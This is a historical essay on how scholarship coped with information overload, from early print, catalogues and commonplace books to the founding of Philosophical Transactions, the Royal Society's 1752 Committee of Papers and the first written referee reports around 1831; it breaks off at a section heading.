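# How scientific journals and peer review absorbed new authors, from the printing press to AI-written research

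## What a scientific journal does, and how readers coped with print before 1665

A scientific journal is a periodical in which researchers report their findings to one another. Most journals today practise peer review, which means that experts in the field judge a paper before the journal publishes it. Journals date from 1665, and peer review in its present form is much younger. Both took shape as scholars tried to deal with a recurring problem. When a new technology makes it easier to present claims to scholars, more people do so, but the time that competent readers have to check those claims hardly grows. Printing had this effect in the fifteenth century. Cheap periodicals, mass research funding and the internet later had the same effect, as have programs that write fluent text since 2022.

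An editor decides what a journal publishes. A referee is an expert who reads a submitted paper and advises the editor or committee, usually in a written report. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. A repository, such as arXiv, is a public store of papers whose staff do not send them to referees.

### The four functions

People who study scholarly publishing usually credit journals with four jobs. Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, name them as follows:

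- registration, which puts on record who had a result and when, and so supports a claim to priority (recognised credit for having been first);
- awareness, which brings the result to people who could use it;
- certification, a public signal that the paper met the journal's standard;
- archiving, which keeps the paper available to later readers.

Roosendaal and his co-authors classify registration and certification as functions for authors, and awareness and archiving as functions for readers. They also state a law of the trade: "Authors want to publish more, readers want to read less." Most conflicts over journals come from that mismatch.

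Certification means less than outsiders tend to assume. Roosendaal and colleagues follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that to accept a statement as scientific is to consider it worth further criticism, not to guarantee that it is true, now or later. They describe peer review as a negotiation between an author and an editorial board over how large a claim the article may make, with larger claims being harder to negotiate. Experts can judge a paper before publication, or readers can judge it openly afterwards. Roosendaal and colleagues doubted that judgement after publication would suffice, because someone would still have to filter the extra papers. They also expected faster publishing to strain certification.

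The mathematics publisher MSP, in *Background*, calls dissemination, registration and archiving "legacy functions" that are now easy to achieve by other means. If so, certification is the one function of the four that still depends on scarce expert time.

The four functions are safer to read as a list of jobs that somebody has to do than as an account of what early editors had in mind. Corsi (2016), in *What do you mean by a periodical?*, objects to treating a few authoritative journals of the late nineteenth century as the norm for everything before them. Many periodicals soon closed, came out months after the date on the cover, or filled their pages with text borrowed from other periodicals. Before 1665, printers, librarians, compilers, censors and ordinary readers did parts of the four jobs, and nobody was in charge of the whole.

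### The arithmetic of refereeing

The strain on expert readers comes down to one formula:

reports per referee = submissions × reports per paper ÷ active referees

The numbers below are invented. They describe a field over one year.

| Invented case | Submissions | Reports per paper | Active referees | Reports per referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 3 | 600 | 5 |
| Submissions double, nothing else changes | 2,000 | 3 | 600 | 10 |
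| Submissions double, and so do referees | 2,000 | 3 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Submissions double, and editors refuse half without refereeing | 2,000 | 1.5 on average | 600 | 5 |

If a report takes six hours, doubling submissions can raise each referee's yearly work from 30 hours to 60. Whether it does depends a good deal on where the extra papers come from. If they come from twice as many trained people, the newcomers can referee too, and each referee's load stays the same. The load doubles if the same people write twice as much, or if the new authors cannot or will not referee. It can also rise when nobody writes anything new, because a paper that one journal rejects and a second considers needs two sets of reports.

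Readers in the age of early print had no referees, so each scholar had to judge books for himself. As with papers and referees, the workload depended on the number of books per scholar, and that number was rising.

### Books after Gutenberg

Johannes Gutenberg printed with movable type at Mainz in the 1450s, and by the early sixteenth century every regional centre in Europe had its presses. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968) reports that a hard-working copyist finished two books in a little under a year, while an average early printed edition ran to between two hundred and a thousand copies. She cites a count of 268 printers in Venice who produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, or roughly 370 a year each. Printers had help, but even with ten workers to a shop, each worker would have produced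 nearly twenty times as many books as a copyist. Some firms printed more books than their market could absorb. In Augsburg, the printer Zainer produced 36,000 books when the town had half that many inhabitants.

According to Shelf Awareness' *Life in 1500* (2010), which quotes the historian Ann Blair, humanists around 1500 accused printers of rushing manuscripts into print for profit, with little care for the text, and of distracting readers from the ancient authors who deserved their attention. The Dutch humanist Erasmus added that even good books lose their value when there are so many. In 1525, according to a review in Books and Culture, he asked, "Is there anywhere on earth exempt from these swarms of new books?" The reformer John Calvin wrote of a "confused forest of books", a phrase that Delbourgo (2011), in *Too Much to Know*, quotes from Blair's research.

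These men complained that there were more books than anyone could read, and they also complained about the books' quality. Erasmus thought that bad books harmed good ones. Readers who cannot tell good books from bad without reading them have to trust all of them less.

Complaints about too many books are poor evidence that print caused the problem, because scholars had been making them for centuries. Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, quotes the Dominican encyclopaedist Vincent of Beauvais, who in 1255 gave the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory as his reasons for compiling a digest. The Roman philosopher Seneca had already mocked people who owned more books than they could read. Library sizes are better evidence. A typical French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century would have owned about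 sixty books. A hundred years later Montaigne counted about a thousand, an exceptional private library for its day, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu owned more than three thousand. Painters also began to show scholars among heaps of open books, whereas early medieval artists had shown a man with a single text. Blair cautions that people did not necessarily read the books they owned.

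### Catalogues, indexes, notes and digests

Conrad Gesner, a physician in Zurich, tried to make books easier to find. In the preface to his *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545) he complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to solve the problem. Grolier Club's *Bibliotheca universalis* describes the book as the first international bibliography of authors writing in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, with 12,000 titles. Readers could use it to look up an author's works by name. For readers who knew only a subject, Gesner published the *Pandectae* in 1548, which History of Information's *Conrad Gessner Issues the First General Subject Index* identifies as a key to the first work. It also contained instructions for arranging the books in a library. Gesner took some of his information from printers' own sales lists.

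In *Humanism and Printing in the Work of Conrad Gessner* (2017), Blair shows that Gessner used his printed books to ask readers all over Europe for contributions and to advertise what he planned to publish next. Madeline McMahon notes that his enormous catalogue added to the abundance of books he deplored, and that readers needed another book to find their way around it.

Alphabetical indexes are older than print. Blair (2011), in *Too Much to Know*, traces them to the thirteenth century. Gesner explained how to make one in 1548. The indexer writes each entry on a slip of paper, arranges the slips in order, holds them temporarily with string or a little paste, and then glues them down. To save copying, the indexer can cut passages out of a printed book, and Gesner advised having two copies for this. The Italian physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano boasted that cutting and pasting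 could accomplish in three days what might take a year to transcribe.

A surviving copy of the 1508 edition of Erasmus's *Adages*, a collection of ancient sayings, shows what readers wanted from an index. The edition came with a list of 257 topics in no useful order. An owner of this copy numbered the topics, then rewrote them by hand in alphabetical order with their numbers beside them. He could then look up a word alphabetically, use its number to find it in the printed list, and go from there to the saying. The Basel edition of 1515 included a printed aid for the same purpose. Publishers soon advertised a "most complete" index on title pages, though occasionally the index was missing from the book.

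Commonplace notes were the private equivalent. Scholars copied useful passages into a notebook under topical headings as they read, so that years later they could find what they had gathered on, say, friendship or comets. Francis Bacon thought this "of far more profit and use" than summarising. Teachers differed over the details. Blair describes a Jesuit, Francesco Sacchini, who in 1614 recommended copying every passage twice, once in the order of reading and once by topic, as merchants did with their accounts. Another Jesuit, Jeremias Drexel, kept three notebooks, each with its own alphabetical index: one for bibliographical references with brief comments on their value, one for sayings, rituals and descriptions, and one for historical examples. An anonymous manuscript of about 1637 describes a cabinet for storing notes, though few people could afford to build one. In the version later published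 by Vincent Placcius, a Hamburg professor, the scholar stuck loose slips onto labelled hooks and could move them if he changed his mind about a heading.

All this took a lot of time, and those with money paid others to do it. Bacon gave advice on choosing "gatherers" and "abridgers". Everyone else could buy ready-made abridgements, dictionaries, and florilegia, which are collections of excerpts sorted by topic. The *Polyanthea*, a florilegium first published in 1503, had gone through at least 26 editions by 1681. The Basel scholar Theodor Zwinger's *Theatrum humanae vitae*, a huge compilation of examples from history, began in 1565 at 1,400 folio pages and had grown fivefold by 1604.

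In his essay "Of Studies" (1612), Bacon also advised reading most books only in parts and only a few whole, with full attention. Sacchini, by contrast, told the young to read a few good books from beginning to end.

Opinion on the digests was divided. Gabriel Naudé, the French librarian, thought them necessary because life is short and a learned man has so much to know. But he also told a story that weakens the case for them. A scholar of considerable reputation, who owned about fifty dictionaries, copied more than a page about a difficult word from one of them, then told a friend who was present that readers would suppose the passage had taken him over two days. Readers took visible labour as a sign of learning, and the dictionary let him appear learned without doing the work. Drexel's objections were more practical. He complained that the compilers left out page and chapter numbers, garbled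 passages and names, and relied on only a few authors, and that one large set cost 70 florins before binding.

Nobody measured how well the tools worked. The reprints prove that people kept buying them, and Blair finds that critics and admirers agreed their use was widespread. The tools served awareness well and helped somewhat with archiving, but they did little for certification. Readers could not learn from a catalogue entry whether a book's contents were sound, and copying an observation into a commonplace notebook did not test whether it was true.

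The Hermetic writings show how long a mistake could last in these conditions. Marsilio Ficino translated these mystical texts in 1463, and readers took them for the wisdom of ancient Egypt. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 and many more in the following century. In the early seventeenth century, about 150 years after the translation, the scholar Isaac Casaubon checked the claim on his own initiative and showed that the texts dated from the third century AD.

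### Licences, privileges and unauthorised reprints

Church and state officials read books before publication, though for their own reasons. Under a licensing system, a printer had to submit a text for official approval before setting it in type. In 1515, Pope Leo X forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) interprets the order as an attempt to control what the presses produced because he could not control the presses themselves. In England, Parliament made licensing a statutory requirement in 1662.

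A ruler could also grant a privilege, which gave one printer the sole right to print and sell a given book for a fixed time. A Venetian printer obtained one in 1469, and Eisenstein treats it as a landmark in the history of literary property. In London the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register in which members entered the titles they claimed.

A licenser looked for heresy and sedition, and could approve a book on the motion of the planets even if every figure in it was wrong. A privilege protected a printer's investment in an edition. Neither amounted to certification in the modern sense, but licensing had accustomed authors to the idea that an appointed reader might see a text before the public did. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, soon held a licensing power of its own.

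Privileges also had no force outside the state that granted them. A printer in the next state could set the text again, with new mistakes, and sell it more cheaply. This happened to the cataloguer Gesner. Blair marks two printings of his work as unauthorised, one at Basel in 1551 and one at Padua in 1557. After Galileo published his telescopic observations in *Sidereus nuncius* (1610), other publishers quickly and sloppily copied his pictures of the moon. The pictures were his evidence, so bad copies weakened his argument, and for much of the century readers had trouble finding a reliable edition.

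*Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, from the University of Oregon, records that publishers had begun in the fifteenth century to name themselves on title pages as a defence against pirates. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe went much further. *The Nature of the Book*, a review in The Austin Chronicle, stresses that he controlled every step from writing to distribution. He printed his observations on a press at his own castle and delivered copies by hand to noblemen and universities, which few other authors had the means to do.

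### Did the press make knowledge reliable?

Historians disagree about how much of the reliability we now expect of print came from the press itself. Eisenstein attributed most of it to the press, first in her 1968 article and then at length in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Adrian Johns attacked her account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), and the two debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002.

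Eisenstein's central idea is "typographical fixity". Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, so manuscripts became less accurate as they spread. Printing produced hundreds of nearly identical copies, which gave scholars a stable text to build on. Her clearest evidence is the errata slip, the printed list of mistakes in a book. Erasmus could publish one because his readers all had the same mistakes on the same pages, whereas each manuscript of Saint Jerome's work had its own errors. Printing could also spread a mistake widely. In 1631, London printers left "not" out of the commandment against adultery and paid a fine for it.

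She also points out that print helped texts survive. The Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem *De rerum natura* in 1417. That manuscript has since disappeared, and the survival of the copy made from it was uncertain until a printer issued the text in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. She argues that scholars in astronomy and geography first reproduced the achievements of ancient Alexandria and then surpassed them within a few generations, because they no longer had to recover lost knowledge.

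Other historians had already doubted that print sped up the acceptance of new ideas. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin pointed out that Copernicus's book of 1543, which argued that the earth moves round the sun, had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein answered that astronomers were by then using tables that Erasmus Reinhold had based on the book in 1551. She acknowledged that early printed maps were worse than sailors' hand-drawn charts, and she called her speculations "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky".

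Johns draws his evidence from the seventeenth-century London book trade, disputes over piracy, and what happened to particular books by Tycho, Galileo and others. According to Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a scholar's notes on the book, he concluded that piracy was common enough to keep the trustworthiness of any printed report open to challenge. Accusations of piracy nearly always came with accusations that the text was corrupt. Natural philosophers had to publish to forestall unauthorised versions, but publishing meant submitting to the customs of the trade.

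One of his best cases concerns the history of printing itself. A Dutch history of 1588 credited the invention to Laurens Coster of Haarlem and said a thief had stolen the secret. Antiquarians repeated the story, travellers went to Haarlem to look for traces of Coster, and belief in it grew well into the eighteenth century. Then the French bibliographer Antoine Augustin Renouard examined the manuscript of the 1588 book and found the Coster passage emphatically struck out. The printer had set it anyway, so print had preserved an error that was deleted in the manuscript.

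In a later review, Johns (2006) argues that uniformity, quantity and accessibility were achievements that historians have to explain rather than assume. The book under review, by the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick, supplied a different kind of evidence. McKitterick had compared a great many surviving early books and found variation everywhere, including variation that printing itself produced. Peter Stallybrass grants that Eisenstein's thesis has problems and that many in the field think Johns refuted it, but he maintains that her main argument is even stronger than she made it.

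Eisenstein has the stronger case on preservation. Lucretius's poem is safe because so many copies exist, and the mangled prints of Galileo's moons don't change that. But a reader in 1640 could not assume that a printed picture matched what Galileo saw. He had to know who had printed it and whether that printer could be trusted. Even the errata slip, Eisenstein's own example, works only if somebody finds the mistake, the printer is willing to advertise it, and readers correct their copies.

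The choice between them affects what it means to say that scholarship "absorbed" print. If reliability came with the press, scholarship mostly had to wait for the technology to spread. If Johns is right about reliability, people had to work to absorb print, which raises the questions of who did that work, who paid for it and whether it kept pace with the presses. Either way, the process was slow. Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, started *Philosophical Transactions* in London about two centuries after Gutenberg's workshop. *Celebrating 360 years of Philosophical Transactions* (Dixon and Eaton, 2025) dates the first issue to 6 March 1665.

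## The first journals and collective editing, 1665–1830

Oldenburg ran *Philosophical Transactions* as a private business. He was unpaid as the Royal Society's secretary and needed an income. In 1664 he looked for subscribers to a handwritten weekly newsletter at six to ten pounds a year, but apparently found too few. In *A History of Scientific Journals*, Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues (2022) trace his printed periodical to a letter from Paris that November, inviting him to be the English correspondent for a new review, the *Journal des Sçavans*. The first issue of the French review came out in January 1665. By early February Oldenburg was announcing a similar periodical of his own, devoted to natural philosophy, the old name for the study of nature.

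The Society's booksellers agreed to pay him three pounds for each printed sheet of copy, which should have earned him over £70 a year. In 1667 he complained to the chemist Robert Boyle that he had never made more than £40, "little more than my house rent".

Oldenburg had to search for enough material to fill his pages, whereas a modern editor chooses among papers that authors send in. His first issue contained an introduction and ten items, on subjects including a deformed calf, a German lead ore and whaling near Bermuda. Seven items came from abroad, and five were taken wholly or partly from printed sources. He copied two from the *Journal des Sçavans* without saying so. Only one of the ten, Robert Hooke's sighting of a spot on Jupiter, came from the Society's own work. Oldenburg also abridged, translated and rearranged what he received. For the fourth issue, he cut a pamphlet by the French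 astronomer Adrien Auzout into four items and inserted Hooke's answer to Auzout's criticisms where it fitted.

Oldenburg cared whether reports were true, though he never set out a standard. When a correspondent in Hamburg sent him a new account of how pearls form, Oldenburg thought it "destitute of proof" and asked what it was based on. More often he told readers who had passed the news to whom, and left them to judge how far to trust it. The fellows of the Society had more trust in experiments they had watched together at their weekly meetings. They published most of their own research in books.

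### Did peer review begin in 1665?

Many scientists and publishers believe that peer review began with the Royal Society's journal in 1665. In 2015 the Society's president, Paul Nurse, credited the journal with letting scientists "expose their work to their peers for assessment" from the start. Much of the scholarly support for this story comes from a 1971 study of refereeing by Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton. In *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, Moxham and Fyfe (2017) write that the two sociologists recognised that the referee system had evolved gradually. But their study went straight from the early Royal Society to the twentieth century, and later writers cited it as evidence that someone had invented peer review in 1665. Moxham and Fyfe reject that date. Oldenburg, the journal's editor, did not select among submissions on merit, and he only occasionally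 referred to anyone else's judgement.

In *Peer review as conflict*, the sociologist of science Yves Gingras (2017) separates the idea of peer review from its systematic use, and argues that the idea clearly existed before the first issue came out. He quotes the order that the Society's Council made on 1 March 1665, under which the Council was to license each issue, "being first reviewed by some of the members of the same".

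What happened after the order counts against him. For the twelve years of Oldenburg's editorship, Fyfe and colleagues found only three clear cases in which the Society gave an editorial order:

- In 1665 its president held back an account of a double-hulled ship until the king had seen the results. England was at war with the Dutch.
- In 1672 the Society delayed Hooke's reply to Isaac Newton's paper on colours, so that it would not seem disrespectful to print a refutation so soon.
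- In 1677 the Council ordered the printing of a paper by the Duke of Norfolk, who had been generous to the Society.

None of these decisions depended on whether a paper was correct. During the plague of 1665, when the fellows had scattered, the University of Oxford licensed three issues in the Society's place. In May 1666 Oldenburg told his readers that it was "a meer mistake" to think the Society published the journal. Gingras has shown that the Council had a written rule about reading the journal before it was printed, but the rule concerned a licence to print, and nobody has shown that the Council's members regularly followed it.

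The Society's charter gave it the power to license books, and at least two Council members were supposed to read a work first. Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665), his book of observations through the microscope, is the best test of what their approval meant. Gingras cites the Council's order of June 1664 that members should examine it, and in this case they do seem to have read with care. According to Moxham and Fyfe, the Council tried to persuade Hooke to leave out some of his more speculative passages. When he refused, it insisted that he include a disclaimer freeing the Society of responsibility for them, and the book went ahead.

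The Society's licence meant only that a book had passed the usual check for heresy and sedition and that the Council was willing to be associated with it. The Society could therefore license a book that its own readers partly disbelieved. Moxham and Fyfe know of only one work that it ever refused to license.

### John Hill's satires and the takeover of 1752

After Oldenburg's death in 1677, a series of editors, usually secretaries of the Society, ran the journal for 75 years. Some of them took advice. In 1729 William Rutty wrote to a Swedish engineer about the "difficulties" that remained with his paper on electrified gold leaf. The objections came from one fellow of the Society, John Desaguliers, but Rutty presented them as the Society's without naming him. In 1741 a later secretary, Cromwell Mortimer, asked Desaguliers about a paper on vortices. Desaguliers answered that it was unoriginal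 but easier to follow than Newton, and Mortimer printed it. Neither editor consulted anyone regularly.

By the 1740s nearly everything in the journal came from papers read at the Society's meetings. From 1742 each printed paper carried the date it was read and, if the author was not a fellow, the name of the communicator, the fellow who had submitted it. The Society still denied responsibility for the journal, but fewer and fewer people believed it.

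John Hill, a botanist, apothecary and actor, took advantage of this. He had published in the *Transactions* in 1746 and 1747 and hoped to become a fellow, but his supporters deserted him and nobody nominated him in 1748. In 1750 he published a pamphlet about a fellow of the Society who tries to pass off a chambermaid's pregnancy as an immaculate conception. It was reprinted at least seven times in London. In *A Review of the Works of the Royal Society*, published in 1751, he mocked the journal's weakest papers, going back to its first year.

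One of them described how hunters in Ceylon caught wild ducks by wading into the water with pots over their heads and pulling the birds under by the legs. Hill suggested tying a piece of fat bacon to a long string. Each duck would swallow the bacon and excrete it for the next, and by morning the hunter would have a string of ducks. He added that the Society had suppressed this method because it contradicted the other one.

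Hill's serious complaint was about favouritism. He singled out William Arderon, a Norwich naturalist with 20 papers in the journal between 1744 and 1750, and Henry Baker, a London microscopist and fellow of the Royal Society. Between 1739 and 1766 Baker published 24 papers of his own and communicated 87 by other people, including Arderon.

The president, Martin Folkes, had a stroke in September 1751, and Mortimer died the following January. Within days the Earl of Macclesfield, a member of the Council, proposed that the Society take over the journal. The journal had new rules by the end of May. The Society explained publicly that it had more fellows and that they were sending in more papers, but Fyfe and colleagues conclude from the Council's records that it was really worried about reputation. Hill's influence is an inference, because the records do not mention him, but as early as March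 1752 the *Gentleman's Magazine* connected the plans with an enemy who had tried and failed to join the Society.

Hill had called for a committee of at least three fellows who knew the relevant sciences. It would examine papers before the meetings and again before printing, and would exclude the president and secretaries. Macclesfield and his allies adopted the idea of a committee but gave the work to the existing Council, including its officers. The Council's 21 members became the Committee of Papers.

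### From communicator to secret ballot

After 1752 a paper went through these steps:

1. A fellow communicated it to the Society. Fellows could send in their own work, but anyone else had to find a fellow willing to do it for them.
2. A secretary read it aloud at a weekly meeting, in full or in shortened form.
3. The Committee of Papers met every month or six weeks and considered the secretary's abstract. Any member could ask to hear the whole paper, and the Committee could invite a fellow with special knowledge of the subject to attend and vote.
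4. With at least five members present, the Committee voted by secret ballot, without discussion.
5. A secretary sent the accepted papers to the printer. The rest stayed in the Society's archive.

Vouching began with the first step. The rules of 1752 did not mention this step, which was only a custom, but by the 1780s the president could invoke it as if it were a written rule. The communicator vouched more for the author's identity than for the paper's claims. When a London physician forwarded an anonymous paper on gunpowder in 1791, Joseph Banks, president from 1778 to 1820, demanded the author's name and enough about his home and profession to identify him. Communicators also risked their own reputations, because their names were printed beside the author's.

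This did not always make them careful. In 1783 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, communicated a paper by Patrick Wilson of Glasgow, and the Committee accepted it. Charles Blagden, soon to become a secretary, then discovered that the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande had already published and criticised its main conclusions, and Blagden thought Maskelyne should have known this.

Vouching favoured people with friends or relations in the Society, though it did not shut out everyone else. Henry Brougham, aged 17, knew no fellows when he wrote to Blagden from Edinburgh in 1795, but Blagden communicated his paper on optics. Caroline Herschel, the first woman to publish in the journal under her own name, wrote to Blagden in 1786 to report her discovery of a comet and apologetically mentioned his friendship with her brother.

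The secret ballot let members vote against a colleague's paper without offending him, and the ban on discussion was meant to stop senior members from swaying the rest. But the ban also kept members from asking an author for another experiment. Fyfe and colleagues also wonder how a committee forbidden to discuss papers could agree that it needed an expert. The minute books record only a handful of invitations to experts under Banks.

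The Committee rejected relatively few papers. Moxham and Fyfe estimate that the Society printed about 65% of the papers read at its meetings in the decades around 1800. By Fyfe and colleagues' count, the Committee approved about three-quarters of the papers it considered under Banks. Moxham and Fyfe suggest some reasons: a refusal reflected badly on the communicator, frequent refusals would have implied that the meetings were dull, and many fellows who lived too far away to attend relied on the journal to learn what had been read.

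Most of the selection happened before the Committee voted, and it left few records. Banks and Blagden set the agenda, and they shortened papers or talked fellows out of submitting them. In 1796 Banks received Edward Jenner's paper on vaccination against smallpox. At least one adviser approved of it, but the physician Everard Home reasonably objected that Jenner had too few cases. Because of this objection, Banks declined to have the paper read. The Committee therefore never voted on it, and the journal did not publish one of the most important medical discoveries of the age. Jenner published his findings himself in 1798.

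At other times, luck kept mistakes out of print. In 1785 the surgeon John Hunter thought he had a bone of the roc, the giant bird of Arabian legend. Blagden assumed that the Society would have printed the claim because of Hunter's reputation, but a visiting Dutch anatomist happened to see the bone and recognised it as a tortoise's.

Reviewers noticed little improvement after 1752. In 1756 the *Critical Review* compared the journal to "a collection of rude drawings in a school of young painters". Richard Sorrenson analysed the topics of its papers and found no significant change after the takeover. The reform did protect individuals. Critics could no longer blame one secretary for a foolish paper, because 21 people had been responsible and nobody knew how each had voted.

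### Declining to answer for the truth

The Society printed a notice at the front of the first volume it published on its own account, explaining what its approval meant. In it, the Society stated a fixed rule "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject". The Committee chose papers because their subjects were important or unusual, or because the authors had treated them well. The authors remained responsible for the facts and the reasoning. The Society reprinted this notice for two centuries, ending in 1957 according to Moxham and Fyfe, or in 1959 according to the later history by Fyfe and colleagues.

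An early draft of the notice covered inventors at greater length, which suggests the Society feared that promoters would advertise their schemes as having its support. The notice also explains why Banks would not accept anonymous papers, since a named person had to answer for a paper if the Society did not. Blagden complained of one anonymous submission in 1795 that "it has in appearance no father".

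Taken literally, the notice meant that the Society certified only that a paper was interesting or well presented, but its own officers did not read it that way. In 1800 Blagden read a paper by Nathaniel Hulme, a London physician, on the light given off by fish. He objected to its title and its physics, crossed out long passages and suggested how to rewrite others. He told Banks that one section had to go because "surely the Society cannot give its sanction" to such an opinion. Under the notice the Society gave no sanction to any paper, but Blagden evidently expected readers to assume that it did.

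The Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris accepted the responsibility that London declined. It had a formal duty to judge inventions for the king. When an outsider sent in a paper, members examined it together and wrote a joint report. They could repeat the author's experiments, ask for new ones or require changes, and the process might take a year or more. Gingras describes a case from the 1760s in which Pierre-Toussaint Navier, a corresponding member, submitted a paper on dissolving mercury in acid, and the committee told him to add the citations listed in the referee's report. This is much closer to modern peer review than anything in the Council's order of 1665. Such thorough review delayed publication. The Académie's volumes usually came out two or three years after the date on the title page, while a paper in London could be in print within six months.

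A medical society founded in Edinburgh in 1731 also turned to experts. It announced in its *Medical Essays and Observations* that it would send papers to the members who knew the subject best, without telling authors who those members were. In 1784, while preparing its own *Transactions*, the Royal Society of Edinburgh divided its committee by subject. Members read the papers in advance and discussed them at a meeting before voting.

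### Priority and reprinting

Oldenburg could not always protect an author's priority. In 1669 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens complained that Oldenburg had published Christopher Wren's laws of motion without mentioning that Huygens had independently reached much the same result. Oldenburg answered that the Society had entered Huygens's version in its handwritten register. Huygens did not think a register was as public as print. He published his account in the *Journal des Sçavans*, and Oldenburg reprinted it. George Sinclair, a Scottish natural philosopher with fewer connections, complained the same year that the register omitted his ideas. Oldenburg accused him of plagiarising Boyle.

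Authors were better protected once the journal printed the date of each reading, because they could show when the fellows had heard a result, even if the volume appeared months later. Fyfe (2019), in *What the history of copyright in academic publishing tells us about Open Research*, describes the arrangement as an exchange of gifts in which authors gave the Society their manuscripts and findings without payment, and the Society recorded, dated and attributed their discoveries.

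The date still depended on the president, who decided when a paper was read. Fyfe and Moxham (2016), in *Making public ahead of print*, describe the case of Jan Ingen-Housz, who had discovered that plants need the sun's light, not its heat, to produce oxygen. His former collaborator Joseph Priestley then claimed the discovery. In May 1782 Ingen-Housz sent a defence from Vienna and begged Banks to have it read before the summer break, which lasted until November. Banks replied that two of the three remaining meetings were full and that the paper would take at least 35 minutes. He eventually found time for it after cutting the abuse of Priestley. The Society mislaid papers by the German chemist Lorenz Crell and read them two years or more after he had sent them.

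By then Crell had printed them in his own journal, which displeased Banks. The Society would not publish anything already in print, in any language. Crell protested that academies elsewhere had no such rule.

The Society did not mind editors reprinting papers it had already published, as long as they gave credit. It had no copyright law to rely on, because British legislation did not expressly cover periodicals until 1842. Separate copies of single papers caused difficulty because authors could buy them from the printer before the volume was ready. From 1787 these copies had to name the *Transactions* as their source.

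In June 1802 William Nicholson, who edited a monthly scientific journal in London, reprinted the opening parts of two papers just before the Royal Society's volume appeared. He pointed out that foreign editors did this freely. Joseph Banks, the Society's president, replied that readers abroad needed the translations, while British readers could go to the original. The Society then asked authors to try to prevent reprinting until a month after publication. Editors largely complied, although Banks had only the Society's standing to enforce the request. His argument about British readers was weak because few of them could buy the original. After 1808 the Society had perhaps 200 copies of each part to sell, while Nicholson's journal had sold about 750 copies of each issue in the late 1790s.

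Authors were also finding other places to publish. Gentlemen founded the Linnean Society for botany in 1788, the Geological Society in 1807 and the Astronomical Society in 1820, each with its own periodical. Banks wanted such groups to act as "assistant" societies and pass their best papers to the Royal Society, but the geologists refused in 1809. Somebody who analysed the *Transactions* in 1830 found no botanical paper since at least 1800.

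## Referees and the growth of submissions, 1830–1965

In 1830 two fellows of the Royal Society attacked its management in print. Charles Babbage, a mathematician, published *Reflections on the Decline of Science in England*, and Augustus Bozzi Granville, a physician, published *Science without a Head* anonymously. They took opposite sides in that year's election for president, which the Duke of Sussex, a brother of the king, won against the astronomer John Herschel. But both objected to how the Committee of Papers, in charge of *Philosophical Transactions* since 1752, chose what to publish.

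Granville had gone through the Committee's minute books. Few members came to some of the meetings, and some who came had "not the smallest pretension to any knowledge whatever of the subject". They still voted on summaries, without discussion. Fyfe notes that research was already becoming specialised, so even a well-chosen committee could hardly have covered all the natural sciences.

Babbage cared more about what publication implied about an author. In 1827 he had served on a committee that wanted to make the Society a smaller body of active researchers. Moxham and Fyfe explain that a paper in the *Transactions* could then serve as evidence that its author deserved to belong, so choosing papers also meant judging their authors. The committee proposed that a small group should examine each paper, with enough time to do it properly, and give its reasons. Granville preferred a standing committee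 for each science, because he thought it "vastly objectionable" to rely on the opinions of individuals.

### Whewell's public reports

The Geological Society adopted written reports for all its papers in 1817. In March 1831 John Lubbock, the Royal Society's treasurer, asked the Cambridge polymath William Whewell how the Royal Society might be improved, and Whewell suggested that it publish reports on new research. He had read those of the Paris academy and found them "often more interesting than the memoirs themselves". Under the scheme that followed, two members of the Council would examine a paper and write a joint report, which the Society would print in its new periodical, the *Proceedings*. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) suggests that Whewell has a better claim than Henry Oldenburg to have invented peer review.

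The Committee of Papers commissioned the first joint reports in December 1831. Samuel Hunter Christie and John Bostock read Michael Faraday's paper on producing electricity from magnetism and agreed that it was important. Whewell and Lubbock read a paper by the astronomer George Airy on a slow irregularity in the motions of the Earth and Venus, but they disagreed about it. Lubbock disliked the way Airy had applied the mathematics of Laplace and Lagrange. Whewell thought this was a difference of opinion that did not affect the paper's merit. After several rounds of letters, Lubbock signed a revised version of the report that mentioned "some peculiarities" in the method. *Referee's report by William Whewell and John William Lubbock*, which is eleven pages long and dated 12 January 1832, recommended Airy's paper as the first specific improvement in the solar tables by an Englishman since Halley.

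That November the Duke of Sussex announced that the Council would allow no paper into the *Transactions* without a written report from at least one of its members. He hoped this would become a permanent law. But the joint public reports lasted only about a year.

In their history of the Society's journals, Fyfe and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the workload. The Council's 21 members accepted about 30 papers a year for the *Transactions*, and also had to consider those they turned down. Good manners meant that the Society could print only favourable reports, so two busy men might spend weeks on a mediocre paper and write a report that could not be published. The dispute over Airy's paper had also shown how long two experts could take to agree on a text, even when both wanted to publish. And the Society was still printing its notice of 1752, in which it denied ever giving an opinion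 as a body.

From then on referees usually wrote separately, and the Society kept their names and reports confidential, which made the referees franker. Ferlier, in *Referee Reports*, quotes the zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester, who turned down a paper on the anatomy of birds by a man he liked. He asked the secretaries to keep his letter private because he did "not wish to appear as the special instrument of pain to him".

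Secrecy also made referees harder to challenge. In 1852 the young zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley expected the anatomist Richard Owen to referee his paper on molluscs. He told his sister that Owen would not be able to say a word against it but would "pooh-pooh it to a dead certainty". Huxley had recently become a fellow and managed to keep the paper from Owen, which an author with no friends inside the Society could not have done.

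### What the early referees did

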